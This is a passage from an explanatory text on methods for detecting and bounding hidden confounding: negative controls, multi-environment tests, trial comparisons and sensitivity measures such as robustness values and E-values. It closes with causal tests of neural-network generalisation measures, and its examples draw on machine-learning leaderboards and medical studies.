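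The value of m depends on the units of the two scores, so Rohde and Hazlett also offer a version that divides each bias by the standard deviation of its score within the treatment groups. Standardising makes different kinds of outcome easier to compare, but it doesn't make equal confounding any more likely. Assuming equal confounding on the standardised scale gives a corrected effect of 4.9 points.

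An earlier measurement of the same outcome is often a good control, since filtering cannot affect a model released before the developer began to filter. Difference-in-differences, a common method in economics, subtracts the earlier gap from the later one. This assumes m = 1 and d = 0. Economists call the assumption that m = 1 "parallel trends", meaning that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the treatment. If the developers who later took up filtering already led by 12 points, the method gives the correct effect of 0. If they led by only 8 because money mattered less at the time, it gives an incorrect effect of 4.

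Rohde and Hazlett tried their approach on 5,000 simulated adults, with exercise as the treatment, heart disease as the outcome and vitamin supplements as the negative control treatment. The hidden confounder was socioeconomic status, which increased exercise, vitamin use and, rather oddly, heart disease. Exercise actually reduced the probability of heart disease by 10 percentage points, but without a correction it seemed to raise it by 17 points. Assuming that exercise and vitamin use were equally confounded gave an estimated increase of 1 point on the original scale and an estimated reduction of 2 points on the standardised scale. Both are much closer to the truth, but neither is a good estimate. The confounding of exercise was 1.45 times that of vitamin use on the standardised scale, so a researcher who considered ratios from 0 to 3 would have obtained a wide range of estimates that included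 the correct one.

Equal confounding is more plausible when both comparisons use the same outcome. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (Ye, Chen and Zhang, 2022) therefore uses a placebo sample, a group of cases that the treatment cannot affect. It cites a study of whether minimum wages and an American tax credit for low earners reduce deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide. The placebo sample in that study was college graduates, few of whom earn the minimum wage or qualify for the credit. On the leaderboard, a placebo sample might consist of developers who bought text that was already clean, so their filters removed nothing. If filtered models still led by 12 points in this group, the analyst could subtract that lead from the 12-point lead in the main sample, which would give an estimated effect of 0.

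In simulations with a true effect of 1, ordinary estimates were too high by about 1.2, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect. A regression that subtracted the placebo sample's gap had an average error of practically zero, and about 94 per cent of its intervals contained the true effect. But Ye and colleagues had designed the simulations so that confounding was equal in the two samples. The regression equation also had to be correct. Leaving out one interaction between the background variables made the estimate too low by about 0.36.

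### When a control finds nothing

Ye and colleagues point out that a test may find no bias because it has too little power. With 50 models on the leaderboard instead of 1,000, the standard error of the transcription gap would be about 3 points. The test would then miss the confounding about half the time, even though the estimate for filtering would still be wrong by 12 points on average.

A weak control has the same problem even in a large data set. If a large budget added only 1 point to transcription instead of 10, the expected gap would be 0.6 points, and the test would detect it only about 16 per cent of the time with all 1,000 models. A confidence interval for the gap is therefore more informative than the test result alone. If the analyst believes that budget could affect the benchmark twenty times as strongly as transcription, an interval from −0.7 to 1.9 is consistent with a bias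 of up to 38 points, even though it includes zero.

As with other probes, a control that does not share the confounder at all cannot detect it, however large the sample. For example, W would show no gap if the only confounder were a habit of adding benchmark-like questions to the training text. The best control therefore depends on which confounder the analyst is worried about, and an analyst worried about several may need several controls.

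### Comparing environments

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, test for hidden confounding without a negative control. They need data from many environments, such as hospitals, schools or regions, that share the same causal graph but may differ in the strength of the effects. They mainly assume that the mechanisms that assign treatment and produce the outcome vary independently across environments. Knowing that one hospital prescribes a drug unusually often should then not help predict how its patients would fare with or without the drug.

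A hidden confounder can make the two mechanisms look dependent. Laboratories could serve as environments in machine learning, though Karlsson and Krijthe did not study this case. Suppose half the laboratories on the leaderboard are rich and give a large budget to 80 per cent of their models, while the other half are poor and give a large budget to 20 per cent. Everything else works as before.

| | Share of models filtered | Average of unfiltered models | Apparent effect of filtering |
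|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratories | 68% | 50.0 | 8.8 |
| Poor laboratories | 32% | 41.2 | 8.8 |

Laboratories that filter more also get better scores from their unfiltered models, which is suspicious if the two mechanisms are supposed to be independent. This happens because laboratories with more large-budget projects filter more often, and more of their unfiltered models also had large budgets. An analyst who looked only at the apparent effect of filtering might think it was robust, because it is the same in every laboratory.

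The test looks for such patterns in three steps:

1. In each environment, fit one regression that predicts the treatment from the measured background variables, and another that predicts the outcome from the treatment and those variables.
2. Calculate the covariance, across environments, between each coefficient of the first regression and each coefficient of the second. The test statistic T is the square root of the sum of the squared covariances.
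3. Resample the data 1,000 times, refit the regressions each time, and shuffle the treatment coefficients between environments before recalculating T. Reject if the original T is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled values.

The laboratory example has no background variables, so the first regression has one coefficient, the share of models filtered. The second has two, the average of the unfiltered models and the apparent effect. The share covaries with the average (0.18 × 4.4 = 0.8) but not with the apparent effect, which is constant, so T is 0.8. Resampling in the third step accounts for errors in the estimated coefficients. When Karlsson and Krijthe left out the resampling, the test rejected correct models too often.

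Karlsson and Krijthe proved for a linear model that the test can detect a hidden confounder only if treatment assignment or the confounder's distribution differs between environments. If every laboratory had the same mix of budgets and the same filtering habits, each would have a 12-point bias and the test could not detect the confounder.

The test can also reject when there is no confounding within any environment. Suppose skilled laboratories filter more of their models and also write better training code, but every laboratory chooses at random which models to filter. Comparisons within each laboratory would then be fair, but a laboratory's share of filtered models would still correlate with its scores. Laboratories also copy each other's methods, often several at a time, which could link filtering to other choices that affect scores. This makes the independence assumption harder to defend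 for language models than for hospitals with different prescribing policies.

A third possible reason for a rejection is that the equations are wrong. The following simulations used 100 environments with 100 cases each. The true relationships were cubic, and outcomes differed between environments for reasons unrelated to confounding.

| Test | Rejections without a hidden confounder | Rejections with a hidden confounder |
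|---|---|---|
| Coefficient test with cubic equations | 4% | 100% |
| Coefficient test with straight lines | 65% | 53% |
| Karlsson and Krijthe's earlier test, based on conditional independence | 11% | 35% |
| Test for equal outcomes across environments | 38% | 34% |

With the right equations, the coefficient test made almost no mistakes. With linear equations, it rejected more often when there was no hidden confounder than when there was one. The last test in the table checks whether cases with the same treatment and background have the same distribution of outcomes in every environment. It cannot distinguish hidden confounding from ordinary differences between environments, though in other simulations it was the most powerful test when there were few environments. The coefficient test gained more from additional environments than from additional cases in each. This seriously limits its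 use for language models, because few laboratories have released enough comparable models to fit two regressions per laboratory.

Karlsson and Krijthe also used records of American twin births from 1989 to 1991, with the state of birth as the environment. Only the background variables and states were real, although they describe the data as real-world. They generated the treatments and outcomes from five of the background variables, then hid some of the five from the tests. The coefficient test detected the hidden variables more often than its competitors, and it rejected less than 5 per cent of the time when all five were visible. The experiment shows that the method can work with realistic background variables, but not that real mechanisms vary independently. Karlsson's dissertation, *Safer causal inference* (2026), extends the multi-environment approach to checking instruments and mediators.

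### Comparing an observational estimate with a trial

A randomised trial provides more direct evidence, but it may not cover the cases that matter most. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (Hussain, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of carfilzomib, a cancer drug. A 2015 trial tested treatments that included it on patients whose multiple myeloma had returned or resisted earlier treatment. Until 2020, no trial had covered newly diagnosed patients, and analyses of one observational data set reached conflicting conclusions about them. That data set included both groups, so researchers could check whether each analysis reproduced the 2015 trial's result for previously treated patients before trusting it for newly diagnosed ones.

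The same approach could work for language models, with small models as the group that the trial covers. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 small models, filters the data for a random half of them, and finds an effect of 0 with a standard error of 2 points. Among 400 small models on the leaderboard, filtering seems to add 12 points, with a standard error of 1.3. The test statistic is

z = (12 − 0) / √(1.3² + 2²) = 5.0,

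which is far above the usual threshold of 1.96. The analyst should reject the leaderboard analysis and distrust its estimate for large models as well. If the bias among small models were only 3 points, the test would detect it just 24 per cent of the time.

When there are several observational estimates, Hussain and colleagues reject those that disagree with the trial in any shared subgroup. For subgroups outside the trial, they report a range that covers the confidence intervals of all the remaining estimates. In large samples, the range is valid if at least one of the original estimates is right for every subgroup.

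They tested the method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a trial of hormone therapy alongside an observational study. They created biased versions of the observational study by removing selected participants, and hid the trial's results for some subgroups to see how well the method could predict them. Across 1,184 such tasks, the method kept the original observational study 99 per cent of the time. Its ranges averaged 8 percentage points wide, compared with 42 when they combined the studies without rejecting any. The ranges contained the trial's estimate for the hidden subgroup in only 45 per cent of tasks, about the same as the 44 per cent for intervals from the original observational study alone. Uncertainty in the trial's own estimates may partly explain these low rates.

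An observational study can also agree with a trial on average but be wrong in particular groups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies*, Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2023) therefore look for disagreement across all combinations of the measured background variables, without choosing subgroups in advance.

Their method calculates a value ψ for each case, constructed so that its average at any given background is the observational estimate of the effect minus the trial's. If both studies are sound and the effect is the same in both, that average is zero for every background. The test statistic is the average of

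ψᵢ × k(xᵢ, xⱼ) × ψⱼ

over all pairs of different cases, where k measures how similar their backgrounds are. It is large when similar cases tend to have errors in the same direction. The calculation also yields a witness function, which shows for which backgrounds the two studies disagree most and in which direction.

The test compares effects rather than average outcomes, so some harmless differences between the studies don't affect it. If the trial had used a harder version of the benchmark that lowered every score by 5 points, the effect of filtering would be the same, and the lower scores would not cause the test to reject.

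Hussain and colleagues applied it to resampled data from the Women's Health Initiative. They created selection bias by removing some of the untreated women who had stayed healthy, which made hormone therapy look better than it was.

| Share of these women removed | New test | Comparison of overall averages | Comparison of preset subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 32% | 17% |
| 5% | 67% | 58% | 40% |
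| 10% | 94% | 88% | 67% |
| 15% | 100% | 98% | 91% |

The percentages are rejection rates. The new test detected the added bias most often, but it also rejected the unaltered study 29 per cent of the time. The first row is not a reliable estimate of the false rejection rate, because the unaltered study may itself have been biased and resampling repeats any chance difference between the original samples.

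A rejection can also mean that the effect really differs between the trial and the observational study. Filtering might do nothing for the fairly clean text one laboratory used in its trial but add 12 points for developers who start with raw web pages. Unless the analyst has recorded the quality of the original text, she cannot distinguish this from hidden confounding. The witness function may show where the two studies disagree, but it cannot show which explanation is right. Agreement between the studies doesn't rule out hidden confounding either, because a confounder might affect only the large models that the trial left out.

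### Trials of models that people use

Updating a model that has already been through a trial raises the same problem of extending the result to something the trial did not include. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, consider systems that advise people, such as software that alerts doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A trial might randomly assign hospitals to one of several models or to none. A hospital would then like to know, without running another trial, whether an updated model would help patients.

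Trial data can answer part of this question, because the new model will often give the same output as one of the old ones. But doctors may respond differently to the same alert if they trust the new model more. Chen and Oberst therefore make two assumptions. Performance monotonicity means that, for the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. The neutral action assumption means that when a model raises no alert, doctors act as if they had no model, however well it performs.

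Researchers can test both assumptions if the trial includes at least two models that perform differently. To test the first, they look at patients for whom the models give the same output. If these patients do worse in the hospitals with the better model, and the difference is too large to be chance, the assumption is false. To test the second, they look at patients for whom neither model raises an alert. Any difference in outcomes between the hospitals that is too large to be chance refutes the assumption. Such a difference could arise if frequent alerts about other patients distract the doctors.

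Randomisation removes confounding between the choice of model and the patients' health, but a rejection can still have more than one cause. The tests assume that a model affects patients only through its outputs and a single measure of its performance. If the better model is also slower or harder to use, patients may do worse for that reason. Researchers might also have chosen a measure, such as overall accuracy, that has little to do with how much doctors trust the model.

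Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model helps patients. Chen and Oberst simulated two new models, one with an accuracy of 62.5 per cent and the other with 47.5 per cent. Under the simulation's equations, 48 per cent of patients would survive with the first model and 71 per cent with the second. The more accurate model raised alerts for the most obvious cases, where an alert did little good, and missed patients who would have benefited much more.

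Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, argue that performance monotonicity probably fails in most settings, because people who trust a model will also follow its mistakes. In their version, better performance improves outcomes when a prediction is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. They also assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one would have. Researchers can test this second assumption on cases that one trial model got right and another got wrong, and reject it if outcomes were better with the model that was wrong.

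Zhang and colleagues stress that passing these tests does not validate the assumptions. The assumptions apply to every individual and to models nobody has tried yet, but the tests only compare averages for the models in the trial. If correct alerts saved ten patients and harmed five, the average would improve and the test would not reject the assumption, even though it was false for those five.

If the assumptions do hold, they can narrow the range of possible outcomes considerably. Zhang and colleagues used background data from a real experiment on bail decisions to simulate judges who received alerts about defendants likely to miss their court date. They measured outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewarded appearance in court and penalised requiring bail. For an updated model that raised far more alerts than the one in the trial, Chen and Oberst's method gave a range 0.70 wide. The new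 method gave a range about 0.33 wide, from 0.43 to 0.76, which contained the true value of 0.73.

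## How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Negative controls, multiple environments and trials all require data beyond the original table. An analyst without such data can still carry out a sensitivity analysis, in which she calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn her result. Epidemiologists used this reasoning in the 1950s in the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

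### Impact times imbalance

Suppose that the score depends on filtering F and a hidden cause Z:

Y = a + τF + γZ + noise,

where τ is the effect of filtering, γ is the effect of the hidden cause, and the noise is unrelated to both. Filtered models average a + τ + γ × (their average Z), and unfiltered models average a + γ × (their average Z). Subtracting the second from the first gives

apparent effect = τ + γδ,

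where δ is the imbalance, the difference in average Z between the two groups. The omitted-variable bias is therefore γδ. For budget on the leaderboard, γ is 20 and δ is 0.6, so the bias is 20 × 0.6 = 12 points, which is the whole gap.

An analyst without the budgets knows only the 12 points, but she can calculate what different hidden causes would do to them.

| Effect of hidden cause on score | Imbalance | Bias | Corrected effect of filtering |
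|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 24 | −12 |

The imbalance of a yes-or-no cause can't exceed 1, so a single such cause must add at least 12 points to explain the whole gap.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises the formula as "impact times imbalance" and warns against reading the imbalance as the hidden cause's effect on the treatment. The two are equal on the leaderboard only because half of all developers have large budgets and half of all developers filter. If just 10 per cent had large budgets, a large budget would still raise the probability of filtering by 0.6, but the imbalance would fall to 0.28 and the bias to 5.6 points.

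### The robustness value

The formula is harder to use when the hidden cause has no natural units. It is not obvious what a one-unit increase in a team's skill would be, or how to combine skill with budget. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore measure strength by partial R², the share of the remaining variation in one variable that another explains once the analyst has adjusted for everything she measured. In these terms,

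bias = √(R²_Y × R²_F / (1 − R²_F)) × (standard deviation of Y) / (standard deviation of F).

R²_F is the share of the variation in filtering that the hidden cause explains, and R²_Y is the share it explains of the variation in scores that filtering does not explain. The standard deviations are also measured after adjustment. Budget explains 36 per cent of the variation in filtering and 39 per cent of the remaining variation in scores. Scores have a standard deviation of 12.8 within each filtering group, and filtering, coded as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives √(0.39 × 0.36 / 0.64) × 12.8 / 0.5, which is again 12 points.

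The robustness value reduces this to one number by supposing that the hidden cause explains equal shares of both. It is the share at which the estimate would fall to zero:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = t / √(degrees of freedom).

Ordinary regression output includes both ingredients. On the leaderboard, t is 14.8 with 998 degrees of freedom, so f is 0.47 and the robustness value is 37 per cent. A hidden cause that explains less than 37 per cent of both filtering and the remaining variation in scores cannot account for the 12 points. Budget, at 36 and 39 per cent, is just strong enough. A cause that explained about 33 per cent of each would be enough to make the estimate non-significant at the 5 per cent level. A cause that explained all the remaining variation in scores would need to explain only 18 per cent of the variation in filtering to account for the 12 points.

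Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey from Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace. The estimated effect was 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a robustness value of 13.9 per cent. The leaderboard estimate has a much higher robustness value but is entirely wrong. Knowledge of how the violence happened supports the Darfur estimate. The bombing was crude, and the attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers, so there was less scope for a strong confounder within a village. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore refuse to name a value above which a result is safe.

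No such cut-off could work as a test for hidden confounding. The robustness value depends only on t and the degrees of freedom, so it is also 37 per cent in the observationally equivalent world where filtering really adds 12 points. The analyst can use it to identify which hidden causes she needs to argue against, but she has to base the argument on something else. More data would not help either. With a million models, the t-value would be much larger, but the robustness value would still be 37 per cent.

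The linear formula has a counterpart for effects estimated with machine learning. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) write the bias as a product. One of its factors is the correlation between two errors caused by omitting the confounder, one in predicting the outcome and the other in the treatment part of the analysis. This correlation can be zero even for a very strong confounder. For example, suppose a confounder U is normally distributed around zero, the treatment is U², and U also adds directly to the outcome. U then explains all the remaining variation in both, but omitting it produces no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated. Assuming a correlation of 1 gives the worst case.

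Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) use the same mathematics in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* to bound how badly a language model might do on a new collection of texts. The omitted variables are differences, such as who wrote or labelled the text, that the model's representation of it does not capture. If researchers have labels for the new texts, they can check their assumptions by measuring the actual loss and working backwards to a strength of omitted variables that would account for it.

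### Risk ratios and the E-value

For yes-or-no outcomes, medical researchers often use the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. Suppose that 60 per cent of filtered models and 30 per cent of unfiltered ones pass a coding test, a risk ratio of 2. If a hidden cause is at most u times as common in one group as in the other, and makes passing at most v times as likely, it can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of no more than

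uv / (u + v − 1).

The E-value is the strength at which a cause with u = v could just explain the result. Setting both to x gives x² / (2x − 1) = RR, or x² − 2RR·x + RR = 0, and the larger solution is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If one of the two links is weaker than that, the other must be stronger. For example, a hidden cause only 2.5 times as common among filtered models would have to make passing at least 6 times as likely. A hidden cause that reaches these values could explain the whole association but might not, since a rare cause, for instance, would produce less bias.

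VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding to show how the E-value differs from a p-value. In one study, women who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer, with a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. (For risk ratios below 1, the formula uses the inverse.) In the other, breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001 and an E-value of 1.8. The evidence for an association was stronger for leukaemia, but a much weaker confounder could explain that association away.

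The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it does not show which confounders exist. Authors tend to interpret it in their own favour. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that few authors who used E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results, and that the E-values these few reported overlapped with those of more confident authors. In reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, written by proponents of the measure, recommends that authors name specific confounders they might have missed, compare the E-value with known associations, and also report the E-value for the confidence limit. In the ovarian cancer study, the E-value is 3.4 for the estimate and 1.8 for the confidence limit.

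### Simulating a hidden cause

DoWhy can calculate robustness values and E-values, and it can also simulate a hidden confounder. The analyst chooses how strongly the simulated variable affects the treatment and the outcome, and the software changes both columns accordingly and repeats the analysis. Unlike the random common cause refuter, this procedure can change the estimate substantially. By trying a range of strengths, the analyst can look for the point where the estimated effect disappears or changes sign.

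The simulation adds confounding to data that may already be confounded. On the leaderboard, it would start from 12 points, which already include the bias from budget, and show how far one more hidden cause could move that figure.

The default settings can also mislead. According to PyWhy's documentation, the simulated confounder affects a yes-or-no treatment by flipping its value with a chosen probability. Exactly half the models on the leaderboard are filtered, so half the flipped models are filtered too. The simulated variable is therefore balanced between the groups and creates no confounding, however strongly it affects the score. A flip probability of 0.1 would still reduce the estimate from 12 to 9.6 points, because a tenth of the models would have the wrong label. An analyst might mistake this drop for mild sensitivity to confounding.

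Another function in the library constructs a confounder to fit the existing columns. It predicts the treatment and the outcome from the measured variables, then draws a new variable whose average is a weighted sum of the two prediction errors, so the new variable correlates with both the treatment and the outcome. The function chooses the weights to make these correlations similar to those of the strongest measured confounders. It then removes the part of the new variable that the measured confounders predict.

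None of these procedures has a built-in threshold for rejection. Sharma and colleagues say only that an estimate should not be "too sensitive" to an added common cause, and they consider it a key limitation that sensitivity analysis is qualitative.

### Measured causes as a yardstick

Analysts often judge whether a hidden cause of the required strength is plausible by comparing it with causes they have measured. Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2009), in *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits*, called this benchmarking. The Darfur study used gender as the benchmark, because the attackers singled out women for sexual violence and could see little else about their victims. A hidden cause as strongly related to injury and attitudes as gender would leave 77 per cent of the estimated effect, and one three times as strong would leave 32 per cent.

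Comparing a hidden cause with a measured one can mislead even if the two are exactly alike. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated two such causes and a treatment that had no effect. Adjusting for the measured cause alone gave an estimated effect of 0.5. Using that cause's observed partial R² values as the benchmark suggested that also adjusting for the hidden cause would reduce the estimate only to 0.31, but it would actually reduce it to 0. Omitting the hidden cause distorts the observed values, partly because the treatment is a collider between the two causes. Cinelli and Hazlett derived corrected bounds that give the right answer.

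A correct formula does not help if the measured cause is a poor guide to the hidden one. Suppose the leaderboard records only whether each model has a novel architecture, which affects scores but has nothing to do with filtering. With 1,000 models, novelty would explain about 0.1 per cent of the variation in filtering by chance. The analyst might think she is being cautious if she allows for a hidden cause that explains ten times as much of the variation in filtering and all the remaining variation in scores. The bias would be only about 2.6 points, so she would report an effect of at least 9.4 when the true effect is 0. DoWhy's simulation can lead to the same mistake, because by default it takes its range of strengths from the measured confounders.

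*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) re-examines how minimum wage rises in some American states in 2007 affected teenage employment. Adjusting for county characteristics changed the estimate from −2.77 to −3.66 per cent, a shift of 0.89 points. But the same comparison for 2006, before the rises, already showed a difference of −3.8 per cent. If whatever caused that difference continued into 2007, its bias would be more than four times the shift from adjusting for all the measured characteristics.

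Basu (2023), in *Covariate Benchmarking for Sensitivity Analysis*, objects that Cinelli and Hazlett's bounds assume that the hidden cause is uncorrelated with the measured ones, which is rarely believable. Without that assumption, his derivation gives a minimum for the strength of the hidden cause's link with the treatment, but the analyst needs a maximum. One possible answer, found in Cinelli and Hazlett's paper, is to apply the comparison only to the part of the hidden cause that the measured variables do not predict. This is mathematically sound, because adjusting for the measured variables already accounts for the rest, but it makes the judgement harder. If the leaderboard listed staff numbers, the analyst would have to compare them with the differences in budget between developers with equally large staffs, and few people have intuitions about that.

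Diegert, Masten and Poirier give a more general defence in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025). They imagine that researchers measure a random half of a long list of possible causes. A good measure of the hidden half's importance relative to the measured half should then be close to 1. They prove that Cinelli and Hazlett's measure has this property under certain conditions, while Oster's, the most popular measure in economics, can approach any number. In *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022), they propose another measure, which allows hidden and measured causes to be correlated. They applied it to a study of how life on the American frontier shaped later attitudes, which had used Oster's method to dismiss concerns about omitted variables. The effects on voting and property taxes held up, but those on questionnaire answers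 were often sensitive to hidden causes.

Diegert and colleagues use the random half to compare measures and do not claim that researchers choose their variables this way. The columns on public leaderboards are far from a random selection. Developers often withhold model size and training data, which are among the most likely causes of a high score, so a benchmark based on the published columns will probably be too low.

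## Testing what causes neural networks to generalise

Researchers who run a hyperparameter sweep know the exact values of many potential confounders and have used this knowledge to test explanations of why neural networks generalise.

A network's generalisation gap is its error rate on new data minus its error rate on the training data. Modern networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet the gap is often small. Many explanations attribute the small gap to a low value of some complexity measure, a number calculated from the trained network, such as its sharpness or weight norm. If such an explanation is causal, lowering the measure should shrink the gap.

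A correlation across the sweep cannot establish this. For example, sharpness and the gap could rise and fall together under either of these graphs:

- batch size → sharpness → gap
- sharpness ← batch size → gap

Only the second graph implies that sharpness and the gap are independent given batch size, so a test of that independence might refute it.

To show how little a correlation can mean, Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that reflects a network's depth and is otherwise random. On their networks, its rank correlation with the generalisation gap would be 0.36. Rank correlation here is the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the gap put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Most of the real measures in the study had lower correlations.

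### Comparing networks that share hyperparameters

Jiang and colleagues therefore designed a conditional independence test. They assumed that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some complexity measure, and asked whether a given measure could be the one. The test has five steps:

1. For each pair of networks, record which has the higher measure and which has the larger gap. This gives two signs, V for the measure and G for the gap.
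2. Choose a set of hyperparameters and sort the networks into groups that share the same values of them.
3. Within each group, count how often each combination of signs occurs, and calculate how much information one sign gives about the other.
4. Average over the groups, and divide by the entropy of G within the groups, which is the most information V could provide. The score then lies between 0 and 1.
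5. Repeat for every set of at most two hyperparameters and keep the lowest score.

The quantity in step 3 is the mutual information,

I = Σ p(V, G) × log₂[p(V, G) / (p(V) × p(G))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of signs. It is zero if the signs are independent. The last step follows a rule from causal discovery, which keeps an arrow between two variables only if no set of other variables makes them independent.

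Eight invented networks are enough to show the calculation.

| Batch size | Sharpness of the four networks | Gap in percentage points, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 8, 5, 7 |
| Large | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10, 12, 9, 11 |

They form 28 pairs. In the 16 pairs with different batch sizes, the sharper network always has the larger gap. The other 12 pairs split evenly, so the signs agree in 22 of 28 pairs, or 78.6 per cent. Counting each pair in both orders makes the two values of each sign equally common, and the mutual information is

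1 + 0.786 × log₂ 0.786 + 0.214 × log₂ 0.214 = 0.25 bits.

The entropy of G is 1 bit, so the score is also 0.25. Among networks with the same batch size, the signs agree exactly half the time and the score is 0. This is the lowest score, so the test removes the arrow from sharpness to the gap.

The real study varied seven hyperparameters over three values each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. The researchers trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They stopped each network at about the same training loss, because differences in how closely the networks fitted the training data could otherwise have predicted the gap. They repeated the experiment five times, and once more on photographs of house numbers, with similar results.

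| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.58 | 0.056 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.054 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.033 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.024 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | 0.013 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | 0 |
| The true gap plus random noise (standard deviation 0.05) | 0.44 | 0.050 |

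This version of sharpness depends on how far the weights can change, relative to their own size, before the training error reaches 10 per cent. It did best overall. When only one hyperparameter changed at a time, its average rank correlation with the gap was 0.52, the highest of any measure. It also scored slightly better in the independence test than the true gap with noise added.

The spectral bound, which depends on how strongly each layer can amplify its input, scored higher still. But its correlation with the gap is negative, whereas in theory a low value should guarantee a small gap. The test ignores the direction of the relationship, so a measure can score well even if it consistently predicts the opposite of what happens. The published minimums also seem to omit the division in step 4, because the summary scores for single hyperparameters match the undivided figures. Dividing could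 reverse the order of the top measures, whose scores are close.

Only two measures scored zero, the number of parameters and a closely related one, and neither score rules out the measure as a cause of the generalisation gap. Depth and width together determine how many parameters these networks have, so the number is the same for every network in a group that shares both. Its score would therefore be zero even if it were the only cause of the gap.

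### Two hyperparameters are too few and seven are too many

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, raises a problem with the whole method. If two hyperparameters are fixed, the other five can still affect both the measure and the generalisation gap, but if all seven are fixed, there is nothing left to compare and every measure scores zero.

Suppose that the eight invented networks instead cover every combination of small or large batches, high or low learning rate, and deep or shallow design. The worse settings of the three hyperparameters add 4, 2 and 1 units to sharpness and the same number of points to the gap, but sharpness itself has no effect on the gap. If two networks differ in only one setting, the one with the worse setting is sharper and has a larger gap. The signs of the differences in sharpness and gap always agree, so the lowest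 score over sets of at most two hyperparameters is 1, the highest possible. Fixing all three hyperparameters leaves one network in each group and gives a score of 0. Both scores would be the same if the hyperparameters affected the gap only through sharpness.

Dziugaite and colleagues instead propose judging each measure by the environment where it predicts worst, because they think a satisfying theory should not merely predict well on average. They trained ten networks for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, data set and training set size. An environment is a pair of these combinations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of three blocks against four. Within each environment, they compared the networks from one combination with those from the other, leaving out comparisons where the difference in the generalisation gap was too small to distinguish from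 noise. They scored the measure by its sign error, which is the share of the remaining comparisons in which the measure and the gap change in opposite directions.

All 24 measures failed. Each had at least one environment in which it predicted the wrong direction every time. The failures followed some patterns:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based ones rose with the amount of data when they should have fallen.
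- Changes in depth defeated every measure somewhere. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five.
- Changes in width made so little difference to the gap that only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after the noise filter.

The worst case is a harsh criterion when there are thousands of environments. On the house numbers alone, path norm was correct for every change of depth, and several measures had low errors in 90 per cent of all environments. In a separate analysis, many measures also predicted the size of the generalisation gap better than a constant guess.

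A failure in one environment does not show that a measure has no causal effect. Suppose that extra depth lowers sharpness, which shrinks the gap by 2 points, but depth also widens the gap by 3 points in some other way. The gap grows by 1 point while sharpness falls, so the sign error is 100 per cent even though sharpness affects the gap. The failure refutes the stronger claim that depth affects the gap only through sharpness and that lower sharpness always means a smaller gap. A complete explanation of generalisation would need that claim to be true.

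Dziugaite and colleagues say that they neither claim nor seek to identify causal relationships, because a measure can be useful without being a cause. A linear classifier sorts examples by which side of a boundary they fall on. Doubling all its weights doubles their norm but doesn't move the boundary, so the error rate stays the same. Yet the norm after training can give a valid limit on the error, because it reflects how cleanly the data separate. Admitting only causal measures would exclude this one. The researchers note that a causal explanation would have to survive every possible intervention, but no sweep covers them all.

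### Measures as predictors

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) nevertheless based a contest on the conditional mutual information test. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, they invited people to submit code that calculates a complexity measure, and ranked the entries by their scores on networks the entrants had not seen. The organisers, including Dziugaite and Roy, who co-wrote the critique, described the score as a way to ensure that a measure is "causally informative". The objection about the remaining hyperparameters applies here too, so a high rank is better evidence that a measure predicts generalisation than that it causes it.

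Prediction has improved since then. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) studied margins, the distances from examples to the nearest point where a network changes its answer. Ordinary margins correlated with generalisation in some settings but not in others. A new version that accounts for how real data vary predicted generalisation better than the other measures compared on the competition's networks.

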